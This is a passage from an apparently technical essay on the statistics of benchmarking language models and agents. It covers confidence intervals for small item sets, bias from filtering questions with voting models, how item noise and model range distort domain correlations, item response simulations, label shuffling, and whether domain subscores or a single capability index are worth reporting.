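The normal approximation is least accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. AGORA's weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0% on the 34 health questions. Its estimated standard error is therefore zero, which would mean we could be certain that it can never answer one. The Wilson interval doesn't have this flaw and runs from 0% to 10%. The two methods give similar intervals for middling scores. For example, GPT's 38% in business has a normal interval of 24.5% to 51.5% and a Wilson interval of 25.9% to 51.8%.

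Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single model, and a Bayesian method for the gap between two models on the same questions. Arawjo later compared this Bayesian method with others on 15 to 100 items. The Bonett–Price interval had better coverage in the worst cases and was much faster to compute. It adds 1 to each of the two counts of differing questions and 2 to the total, then applies the usual formula. For a split of 19 to 2 out of 50, this gives

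(20 − 3)/52 = 0.327, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.48.

So even a gap this clear could be anywhere from 17 to 48 points.

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, with fewer than 100 items. On paired pass-or-fail data, the intervals from every bootstrap method contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, even with 100 items. The resulting software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

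Choosing a better statistical method matters mostly when a result is near the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to seven pairs of models whose scores differed by at most 2 points. All four tests found no significant difference for six of the pairs. For the seventh, one version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054. A claim that depends on which version a paper reports is too weak to support a conclusion about specialization.

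### A filter that some of the models voted on

AGORA's questions are also not a neutral sample. To keep the benchmark difficult, Guo and colleagues removed candidate questions that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash all solved. They then ranked these three models and five others on the remaining questions.

The filter biases the comparison against the three models used in it. Suppose both DeepSeek models solve 100 candidate questions, and GPT solves 80 of them. The filter removes those 80 and keeps the 20 that GPT failed. If the benchmark reuses the answers from the filtering step, GPT scores 0 on the 20. An equally able model that wasn't used in the filter, and whose mistakes are unrelated to GPT's, would get about 16 right.

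Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves the general version for filters that keep the questions few models solve. When the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model never scores higher on the questions kept when it votes than on those kept when an outside model votes in its place. Scoring new runs reduces this penalty, because a model may pass a question it first failed through bad luck, but doesn't necessarily remove it. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Li found that the penalty extended to answers given in a different prompt format, which weren't used for filtering.

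AGORA's scores almost certainly come from new runs. At least six of the eight models solved each of 26 questions, always including the four strongest. If the scored answers were the ones used in the earlier vote, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have failed all 26, and at least two of the three weakest models would have solved each one. But those three solved only 41, 23 and 11 questions in the whole benchmark.

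Guo and colleagues checked the filter by giving 102 of the discarded questions to the two strongest models that had not voted. Gemini solved 92% and GLM-5.1 solved 95%, so the questions were easy for strong models in general, and they conclude that the filter does not appear to favour particular models. But GPT had, by definition, solved all 102 and lost credit for them. Restoring these questions would add 102 correct answers to GPT's total and 94 to Gemini's, cutting Gemini's overall lead over GPT from 17 questions to 9. The effect of these 102 is probably smaller than that, since GPT would fail some of them on a second attempt, but the filter may have discarded other questions too.

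The tilt also differs between domains. The filter discarded no questions in health, law or technology, and the sample for finance contained only six. The other 96 came from agriculture, architecture, business and education, and GPT trails Gemini in all four. The filter could therefore explain some of GPT's apparent weakness in those domains and its apparent strength in law and technology.

It is unlikely to explain the business gap, though. Restoring the 24 business questions in the sample would shrink the gap from 34 to 22 points, but only because both models would gain many correct answers. Gemini would still lead by 16 questions instead of 17. Comparing Gemini with GLM is another check, because neither model voted. Gemini leads GLM by 34 points in business and by 5 elsewhere, and the difference between those leads is 2.8 standard errors.

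The scaffold is a more serious alternative explanation. On a subset with 13 questions per domain, GPT answered 5 business questions in the standard scaffold and 10 in OpenHands, which offers more tools. In the standard scaffold, GPT ran out of time, turns or memory on about a quarter of all questions. Its weakness in business may therefore have more to do with how it used a limited budget than with business documents. Thirteen questions are too few to establish this, and the comparison lacks Gemini's score in OpenHands. Still, the gap has so far been observed only between two agents, each a model combined with a scaffold, so it may not hold for the same models in other scaffolds.

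Filters can also affect models related to the voting models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 models in turn. Scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained base as the filtering model, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. Some of this instability was probably noise, because on two of the datasets the strongest filters pushed every model's score into a range of roughly 35% to 45%, where a few questions could change the order. Li found a smaller effect when half of the voting models came from one line, with other models from that line at a modest disadvantage. Two of AGORA's three voters are DeepSeek models.

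### How item noise lowers a correlation

Noise that blurs one gap also weakens the correlations between domains. Suppose each model's score in a domain is its true score plus an independent error. The errors don't change how the two domains' scores vary together, on average, but they make each domain's scores more spread out. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first domain × reliability of the second).

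If the true correlation were 0.9 and the reliability were 0.6 in both domains, the observed correlation would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, even though the models' true order is almost the same in the two domains. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations in a large group of models and a good approximation for rank correlations.

Researchers can in principle reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by 0.6 to recover 0.9, but this also magnifies the uncertainty that comes with a small group of models. For 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.54 has an approximate interval of −0.07 to 0.86. Dividing both ends by 0.6 gives −0.11 to 1.43, which includes every possible positive correlation.

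Reliability depends on which models take the test. Across all eight models in AGORA, law scores have a standard deviation of 23 points and a typical sampling error of 7, which gives a reliability of 1 − 7²/23², or about 0.9. Across the five strongest models, the standard deviation is only 11 points and the sampling error is 8, so the reliability falls to about 0.5. Both reliabilities are slightly too low, because the models share the same questions and some of the luck cancels out. The same 35 questions therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones very well, but distinguish poorly among the strong models.

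### How the choice of models changes the answer

The correlation between two AGORA domains can be high, low or negative depending on where the list of models ends:

| Models included | Rank correlation (rho) between business and law |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.86 |
| The best five | 0.34 |
| The best four | −0.54 |

The three weakest models score at most 12% in business and 17% in law, below all the others in both domains, which alone guarantees substantial agreement between the two domains' rankings. Without them, agreement depends mostly on the order of a few models with similar scores. The negative value should be given no weight, because three of the best four models tie in law and the result depends entirely on GPT, which ranks first of the four in law and joint last in business.

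With this few models, noise and range both contribute to the change. *BenchScope* (2026) shows that range can matter even with many models. It compares scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The correlation is about 0.5 across a wide range of model sizes, but −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Someone moving from a small model to a large one can therefore expect both scores to rise, while someone choosing among models of similar size faces a trade-off between them.

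The range can also narrow when the items are too easy. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents benefit from clarification, reports correlations between models of 0.78 to 0.87 on one benchmark but 0.34 to 0.67 on several combined. The paper gives high pass rates on one of the added benchmarks as a likely reason for the lower correlations, because they leave little variation to correlate.

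Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that their results changed as they added models. They examined four agent safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is safe. Among their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. With twenty models, the correlation fell to 0.16.

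A correlation of 0.85 across nine models has an approximate interval of 0.41 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16. But researchers usually start with the models that are easiest to get and report the correlations that stand out, and either habit can produce a larger error than the interval allows for.

A second result disappeared in the same way. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed less safe on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about the share expected from two unrelated rankings of seven models.

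Seven models were too few to show how the two abilities relate in general, and more items would not have prevented either mistake. The models' scores were already accurate, since comparing their scores on two halves of the items gave a reliability of at least 0.96 on both safety benchmarks.

### Related models

Because models from one developer tend to resemble each other, a group of 12 may contain less information than 12 suggests. Suppose the 12 are six pairs from the same developers, and the two models in each pair have scores with a correlation of 0.7 in both domains. For estimating the correlation between the domains, they would be worth roughly

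12/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 8 independent models.

If *CompAct-Bench* had only eight models, the approximate interval for its rho of 0.62 between search and coding would widen to between −0.18 and 0.93. That interval includes zero, so the correlation would no longer be evidence of any agreement.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by resampling whole developers instead of single models. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm correlates at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), after adjusting for general knowledge. Resampling the eight developers gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, while treating the models as independent would give about 0.4 to 0.9. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is 0.02 with all developers included, and it ranges from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer is left out at a time.

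*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations on office data tasks, and at least 18 of them were Qwen models. This mix is useful for studying how performance changes with size within one family, but a correlation between task categories across all 35 configurations would largely reflect differences among the Qwen models.

The choice of items can also matter more when models come from different families. Li reviews an earlier study that compared descendants of Llama and Qwen with the same total scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the items clearly favoured one family. The researchers turned a near-tie into a gap of 6 to 11 points in either direction by selecting new questions with features that predicted which family would do better. A domain with a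 few dozen items could contain such an imbalance by accident.

### Ten sessions on one task

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about small numbers than most papers and does not rank models on single tasks. Each of four inexpensive models did ten psychology experiments through a web browser, running each experiment ten times with new stimuli every time. A score out of 100 combines whether the agent finished, how accurate it was and whether its behavior showed patterns typical of people.

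Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score and stayed first in all 2,000 resamples of the ten repeats. The order of the other three models depended on how the analysis treated sessions with too little data to measure behavior. Qwen3-VL came last with 26.4 points when those sessions were counted, and third with 48.3 when they were excluded. Fernandez and colleagues say that ten sessions are not enough to compare models on a single task, because the ranges of the models' scores overlap on most tasks even when their averages differ by 20 points or more.

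That caution is sensible for most of the comparisons, but the reason they give is too strict. The ranges are standard deviations, which describe how much single sessions vary. The average of ten sessions is more precise by a factor of √10, or about 3. On a task about risky choices, Gemini averages 86.7 and Kimi K2.5 averages 63.2, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 24.8. If all ten sessions of each model produced usable data, the standard error of the gap is

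√((4.0² + 24.8²)/10) = 7.9,

so the gap of 23.5 points is about three standard errors. On Tiny Alchemy, a game about combining elements, Kimi leads by 78.3 to 54.8, which is 3.6 standard errors. Together, the two tasks show a swing of 47 points with a standard error of about 10.

That swing is probably real, even though it stands out among many possible comparisons. The standard errors are approximate, since a standard deviation estimated from ten sessions is uncertain by about 24%, according to a formula Roig uses. The averages also leave out sessions with too little data, and those sessions may not be a random selection.

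CogArena can't show that Gemini is better at handling risk or that Kimi is better at combining things, because it tests each of these abilities with only one task.

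## Testing a domain profile against chance

The tests in the previous section check one gap at a time, but many benchmark papers publish a whole profile for every model. With 12 models and eight domains, that is 96 numbers, any of which could reflect a real strength or chance. If per-item results are available, one can test whether the profiles as a whole show more specialization than chance would produce, by measuring them twice, simulating models with no special strengths, or scrambling the domain labels.

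### Split halves

A real profile should reappear when the same models face new items. The split-half test imitates new items by dividing the existing ones:

1. Divide the items in each domain into two halves at random.
2. In each half, calculate every model's score in every domain, then subtract the model's overall level and the domain's shared difficulty. Only relative strengths and weaknesses remain.
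3. Correlate these remainders between the halves.
4. Repeat with many random splits and take the median, because any single split can be lucky.
5. Correct for length, since each half has only half the items and is noisier than the full benchmark.

The correction is the Spearman-Brown formula. If the halves correlate at r, the estimated reliability of the full benchmark is

2r/(1 + r),

and for a benchmark k times as long as one half it is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). In the invented benchmark used earlier to illustrate variance components, two halves of 15 items per domain would correlate at about 0.21. The formula turns this into 0.35, which matches the reliability calculated from the variances.

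In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) ran a version of this test on 33 language models. The models answered 1,500 questions from MMLU and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Cacioli sorted the questions into six subject groups of 250, such as natural science and applied professional knowledge. The profiles describe how well confidence tracks correctness, rather than accuracy. The measure is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

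Models' overall values correlated at 0.87 between halves, but their six-domain profiles correlated at a median of only 0.16, or 0.27 after the Spearman-Brown correction. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take roughly 1,600 questions per group, but MMLU's smallest group has only 987. The measure needs especially many questions because it depends on wrong answers, and the typical model made only about 20 errors per group.

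Even the correlation of 0.16 probably overstates specialization. Cacioli's profiles subtract each model's average but not each domain's average, so an order of domains that all models share also raises the correlation. Such an order exists, since confidence tracked correctness best on applied questions in all 500 resamples of the data. Cacioli rightly bases the paper's claims on this shared order and releases the individual model profiles only for exploration.

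A single model can still be a specialist when the median across models is low. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on natural science, and the two intervals are far apart. However, Cacioli singled it out because it had the widest spread of all 33 models, and its run covered only 981 questions.

Splitting the items matters because profiles can look stable when the items stay the same. In Cacioli's data, the profiles of models from the same developer correlate at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.09 for models from different developers. Shuffling the developer labels among the models almost never produced a difference that large. But related models answer the same questions and can share the same quirks on them, so this similarity doesn't show that the profiles would hold on other questions. Similarly, when Cacioli reran the model GLM-5 three months later, the order of its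 six domains correlated at 0.77 with the first run on the same 598 questions. (With six domains, even that could be chance.)

Split halves also can't detect an error that affects both halves. For the first version of the *Atlas*, the program that read the answers failed to find a confidence value in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 responses and filled in 50 each time. As a result, the *Atlas* described an unusual profile for the model, with highly variable confidence that hardly tracked correctness. A random split would have put about 490 of these false values in each half. Questions that depend on the same document cause a similar problem, because some of them will usually land in each half. Splitting by document avoids this.

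### Simulating a single ability

Another approach is to calculate what the score table would look like if no model had any special strengths. This requires a model of how ability leads to passes and failures. In the two-parameter item response model, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. On an item with difficulty 0.5, two models with abilities 0 and 1 have a 38% and 62% chance of passing if a = 1, and an 18% and 82% chance if a = 3. When every item has the same discrimination, this two-parameter model becomes the one-parameter, or Rasch, model.

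Discrimination matters because a domain full of sharply discriminating items widens the gaps between models. The strongest model then has a larger lead there, even in log-odds, without any special ability in the domain. But if models differ only in a single ability, the true order of two models can't reverse between domains, because the more able model has the better chance on every item.

The test has five steps:

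1. Fit the item response model to the real score table, which gives a difficulty and a discrimination for each item.
2. Generate an artificial table of the same size, in which each model has one ability and passes or fails each item at random with the calculated chance.
3. Calculate the measure of interest, such as the correlation between domains, from the artificial table.
4. Repeat hundreds of times. The share of artificial tables with a value at least as extreme as the real one is the probability of the result under a single ability.
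5. Build separate domain abilities into further artificial tables and count how often the test detects them. This share is the test's power.

Without the last step, a negative result could mean either that the domains are not distinct or that the test is too weak to detect a difference.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, carried out all five steps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight domains. They used the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no images. Of the 37 models they ran, 29 gave readable answers to at least 95% of the questions. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, which left 428 for the analysis, with an average accuracy of 17%.

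They compared four measures of domain structure with tables simulated from a single ability:

| Measure | Real value | Average under a single ability | Single-ability tables at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between questions explained by domain labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 25% |
| Extra similarity of questions in the same domain (Cohen's d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 35% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one domain and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% |
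| Median correlation between models' accuracies in two domains | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% |

For the measure in the top row, Sharma and colleagues described each question by which of the 29 models passed it. They reduced these patterns to the three components that capture the most variation, and calculated how much of that variation the domain labels explain. The second measure removes the similarity that a general ability would produce and compares the remaining similarity within and between domains. The third covers only the four domains with at least 50 questions. The simulation shows that a single ability would produce a correlation of 0.81 with this many models and questions, so the observed value is not evidence that domain ability differs from overall ability.

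Of the four measures, therefore, only the correlation between domains shows any sign of domain abilities. Its p-value is still about 0.02 after correcting for four tests.

The power results show how much weight to give each measure. Sharma and colleagues built two or three separate abilities into the simulated tables, each covering a group of related domains, and varied the correlation between them:

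| True correlation between abilities | Detected by domain labels (two / three abilities) | Detected by correlation between domains (two / three abilities) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% / 33% | 13% / 14% |
| 0.8 | 79% / 79% | 26% / 31% |
| 0.7 | 97% / 97% | 50% / 56% |
| 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 97% |

The label measure would usually have detected domain abilities that correlate at 0.8 or less, but it could easily have missed ones that correlate at 0.9.

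The median correlation between domains is low, at 0.43, which is typical of abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. The label measure would have detected abilities that distinct almost every time, so distinct domain abilities can't easily explain both results.

This is probably because the label measure rises only if the same models tend to do well on questions in the same domain, while the correlation between domains falls whenever models change rank from one set of questions to another, whatever the cause. Suppose some models are unusually good at long calculations, and questions that need them are scattered over several domains. With 26 physics questions and 18 engineering questions in the analysis, one domain could easily contain many of these questions and the other few. The models' rankings would then differ between physics and engineering, although neither label describes what the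 models are good at. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would miss abilities that cut across domains.

The 0.68 baseline may also be too high. The simulation drew abilities from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real estimates. But 80% of the real models have estimated abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, with one near −1.8 and only two or three above 0. If the real models are more tightly bunched than the simulated ones, a single-ability model would also produce more rank changes than the simulation suggests. Simulating tables directly from the estimated abilities would test this.

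Guessing is another possible cause. The two-parameter model gives a weak enough model almost no chance on a hard question, but on a multiple-choice test a weak model can guess. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) also fits a three-parameter version, c + (1 − c)P, where c is the chance of passing by guessing. Leaving out guessing could make the simulated rankings too orderly. Overestimated discriminations could do the same, and between 14% and 26% of the estimates were so extreme that Sharma and colleagues had to cap them. But the simulated tables closely matched the real one in split-half reliability (0.95 against 0.96) and in how strongly single questions correlate with the rest of the test, so neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap.

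Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domain scores don't justify claims about distinct capabilities, and the evidence supports this. The tests don't establish their further claim that a single reasoning factor dominates the exam, because the exam could also measure other abilities that don't match the domain labels. The result is also least informative about the strongest models, because the exam measures ability most precisely near −0.35 and much less precisely above 0, where those models are.

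The small number of models is a general problem for this kind of analysis. Item response models come from human testing, where thousands of people may take a test with a few dozen items, while benchmarks test many items on few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulation conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. Simulating from the fitted model, as Sharma and colleagues did, at least shows how large the resulting errors are if the fitted model is roughly right.

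### Item-level analyses of agent benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam is a question-answering test. The models used no tools and took no actions, so the result may not hold for agents. Researchers have fitted item response models to several agent benchmarks, but mostly to measure a single ability rather than to test whether one ability is enough to explain the results.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix 500 real faults in Python projects. The project a task comes from is a natural domain label, and it explains 7% of the variation in task difficulty. This difficulty is shared across agents, so the figure doesn't measure specialization. Bulut's statistical model gives each agent a single ability, made up of contributions from the language model, the scaffold and their pairing. Adding an effect for each pairing of agent and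 project would estimate specialization from the same data.

The data should be checked before this analysis. Bulut found two runs whose published task results contradicted their reported scores. One run marked every task as failed, although the agent had reportedly solved 69.6%. Including the two runs raised the estimated variance of the model–scaffold pairings from 0.29 to 1.67, because a corrupted row looks like an extreme interaction.

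*CWE-bench*, a set of 250 security tasks for agents, also has data suitable for these tests. Each agent attempted every task four times. *CWE-bench* (2026) analyzes these results with a Rasch model, which places agents and tasks on one scale but assumes a single ability.

*BenchScope* comes closest to testing whether agent benchmarks measure several abilities. It counts the independent components of a score table that exceed those in shuffled data, and finds about four to six in SWE-bench Verified and only one in BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. These counts are probably too high, because a single ability can produce more than one component in pass-or-fail data when items differ in difficulty. Data simulated from a single ability would be a better baseline. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, eight components exceeded those in shuffled data, but only one or two reappeared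 when *BenchScope* split the models into random halves.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also lacks a baseline. The researchers combined results from 30 agent benchmarks and estimated models' abilities separately for five kinds of work, such as programming and office workflows. Across 55 models, the main component accounts for 54.8% of the variance in these abilities. They interpret this as a substantial common axis alongside meaningful variation between kinds of work.

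When a model has no result for one kind of work, their analysis fills the gap with the average. Suppose each model had results for three of the five kinds, chosen at random, and a single ability determined all of them perfectly. Filling the gaps would still lower the correlation between any two kinds to 0.5, and the main component would account for only

(1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60%.

A single ability might therefore produce a figure close to the reported 54.8%. Simulating data from a single ability, with the same gaps as the real data, would test this.

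### Shuffling the domain labels

A third test needs no item response model:

1. Calculate the interaction in the real score table, for example by squaring the difference between each domain score and its prediction from the model's level and the domain's difficulty, then adding up the squares.
2. Reassign the domain labels among the items at random, keeping the number of items in each domain the same.
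3. Calculate the interaction again.
4. Repeat several thousand times and count how often the shuffled labels give an interaction at least as large as the real one.

If random groups of items produce profiles as uneven as those of the real domains, the domain labels add no information. The test shuffles the domain labels across items but keeps each item's column of results intact, so noise between runs and similarities between related models affect the shuffled tables the same way they affect the real one.

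Shuffling also mixes easy and hard items, which removes the differences in difficulty between domains. In the earlier example, model A scored 95% on coding and 70% on web navigation, and model B scored 85% and 41%, so A had the same lead in log-odds in both domains. In percentage points, A leads by 10 on coding and 29 on web navigation. After shuffling, each domain contains both kinds of item, and A leads by about 20 in each. With 100 items per domain, the real 19-point difference between the leads is about 2.4 times what shuffling typically produces. The test would indicate specialization with a p-value of about 0.02, even though the leads differ only because web items are harder.

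Humanity's Last Exam shows the same effect. Eight random groups of the 428 questions would explain 7/427 of the variation on average, or 1.6%. The domain labels explain 3.1% in tables simulated from a single ability, because the simulation keeps each question's difficulty and discrimination, which differ between domains. The 3.5% that the labels explain in the real data would probably have counted as significant against shuffled labels, but it is unremarkable compared with the single-ability simulation.

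One remedy is to shuffle labels only among items of similar difficulty, such as those that 40% to 60% of the models pass. This works if every domain has items at every level of difficulty. If all the hardest items are web items, their labels can't be exchanged with those of other domains, and the data can't separate a weakness on the web from a weakness on hard tasks. Another remedy is to fit a single ability for each model first and shuffle only the residuals. Groups of related items, such as AGORA's questions about the same archive, should keep a common label during the shuffle, or the shuffled domains will differ less than they would by chance.

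Shuffling could also help resolve the puzzle in Humanity's Last Exam. If random groups of the same sizes also had a median correlation near 0.43, the domain labels would not be responsible for the models' changes in rank.

A negative result applies only to the labels tested. Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups (the average correlation was 0.17 in both cases), but other groupings of the same questions might work better. Labels can also be too fine. *BenchScope* found that BFCL's 20 categories form only seven distinct groups, and that the categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript measure practically the same skill.

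### When a domain score is worth reporting

A domain score can be too noisy to be useful even when the specialization is real. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005; journal version 2008) sets out a criterion for this in school testing. A mathematics subscore within a larger exam, for example, is worth reporting if it predicts a candidate's true mathematics score better than the total score does.

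Both predictions have an accuracy between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in true subscores that they account for. For the subscore, this is simply its reliability. For the total, it is

(true correlation between subscore and total)² × reliability of the total.

Suppose a domain score has a reliability of 0.60, the benchmark's total has a reliability of 0.95, and the true correlation between them is 0.85. As an estimate of the models' ability in this domain, the total has an accuracy of 0.85² × 0.95 = 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the domain score. The total is therefore the better estimate, on average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the domain would need about 46% more items to match the total's accuracy. With the existing items, the domain score would be more accurate only if the true correlation were below about 0.79.

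Many established exams fail this test. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe an exam for prospective primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy of the subject score | Accuracy of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
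| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score is worth reporting. In a survey of 25 exams that they cite, 16 had no subscore that met the criterion.

Benchmark papers do not seem to have adopted this criterion, although it would be easy to apply. The invented benchmark from the section on variance has five domains of 30 items each. Its domain scores have an accuracy of 0.68, against 0.72 for the total, so they narrowly fail. They would pass with about 40 items per domain. With 150 per domain, their accuracy would be 0.91, against 0.78 for the total.

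The comparison is uncertain when there are few models. With 12 models, a reliability of 0.60 estimated from two parallel sets of items has an approximate interval from 0.04 to 0.87, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 0.69. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether the difference is statistically significant.

The criterion also averages accuracy over all candidates, and the total is least accurate for unusual ones. Sinharay and colleagues describe a candidate on the teachers' exam with a nearly average total but only 12 out of 30 in mathematics. The candidate's predicted true mathematics score is 18.3 based on the total and 13.1 based on the mathematics score. A benchmark that published only totals would hide a specialist in the same way. Haberman also considered predictions that combine the two scores. In the worked example, a combined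 prediction would be more accurate than one from either score alone, with an accuracy of roughly 0.76 to 0.79 depending on the domain's share of the benchmark.

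## Whether one score summarises an agent's ability

A single score per model might be enough for most purposes if a benchmark's total score often predicts a model's ability in a domain better than the domain's own score does. The main evidence for a single score is that benchmarks built by different groups to measure different things tend to rank models in much the same order.

### How closely benchmarks agree

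Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (15 according to its summary, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*). The median correlation is 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 gives a rough idea of how distinct the categories are. If benchmarks in the same category measure the same ability, and only noise keeps their correlation below 1, then the correlation between abilities in different categories, corrected for noise, would be about 0.68/0.79 = 0.86. That is high, but it still allows some models to be better in one category than in another.

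However, as in AGORA, a wide range of models inflates these correlations. Suppose six old models and six new ones take two benchmarks. Every new model beats every old one on both, but within each generation the two rankings are unrelated. Two unrelated rankings of six models have an average Σd² of 35, so the average rho for all 12 models is

1 − 6 × 70/(12 × 143) = 0.76.

This figure is higher than Epoch AI's median, although the benchmarks only rank model generations in the same order, not the models within them. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data, which for one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

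Epoch AI used this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a common scale even when the models were tested on different benchmarks. The index applies the two-parameter item response model to whole benchmarks, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope (discrimination) for each benchmark. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The larger gain on ARC-AGI comes from the benchmark's steeper slope, so it doesn't indicate that the model specialises in ARC-AGI.

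Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index, up from 39 at launch. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Both versions give each model a single capability score, so detecting a second capability requires examining the benchmark results that this score doesn't explain.

### Counting the dimensions

Principal component analysis is a standard way to check whether one score summarises an agent's ability. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With two benchmarks on the same scale, the first component is the sum of the two scores and the second is their difference. If the benchmarks correlate at r, the sum accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance and the difference for (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.73, that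 is 86.5% and 13.5%. The sum represents a model's general level, and the difference shows which benchmark suits it better.

The first component's share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the share is 60% for five benchmarks, as in the calculation for *Messier*, but only 51% for 40. Shares from small and large sets of benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

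Some benchmarks will correlate by chance, so the first component accounts for more variance than the average component even when the benchmarks are unrelated. With 60 models and 30 unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about 9% of the variance, compared with an average of 3.3%. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keeping only the real components that account for more variance than their counterparts in the random data.

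Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies both methods to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, so it amounts to a general capability score. The second component is only borderline significant, and the rest are consistent with noise.

The second component gives positive weights to agentic benchmarks, including office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness".

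Two features of the method make it hard to judge whether a second component is significant. The first component takes half the variance and leaves half for the others, whereas the random data spread all of their variance over noise components. This makes the test too strict for a second component. However, many models lack results for some benchmarks, and the analysis fills each gap using the five most similar models. The filled-in scores resemble existing ones, which can create or strengthen a component. As with *Messier*, a fair baseline would need the same gaps, filled in the same way.

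The split between developers is better evidence that the component is real, because the analysis didn't use developers' names. But it is weaker evidence than ten independent cases would be, since models from one developer resemble each other and probably help fill gaps in each other's data. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

### One ability, or many that rise together

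Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

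Correlations can't distinguish these worlds. Suppose a model's score on benchmark k is

Xₖ = A + Bₖ,

where A is the same for all its benchmarks, each Bₖ is independent, and A and Bₖ each have a variance of 0.5. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.5. In the deep world, A is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, it is how much its developer spent on data and training in every domain. The score tables are identical, and so is every correlation and component calculated from them.

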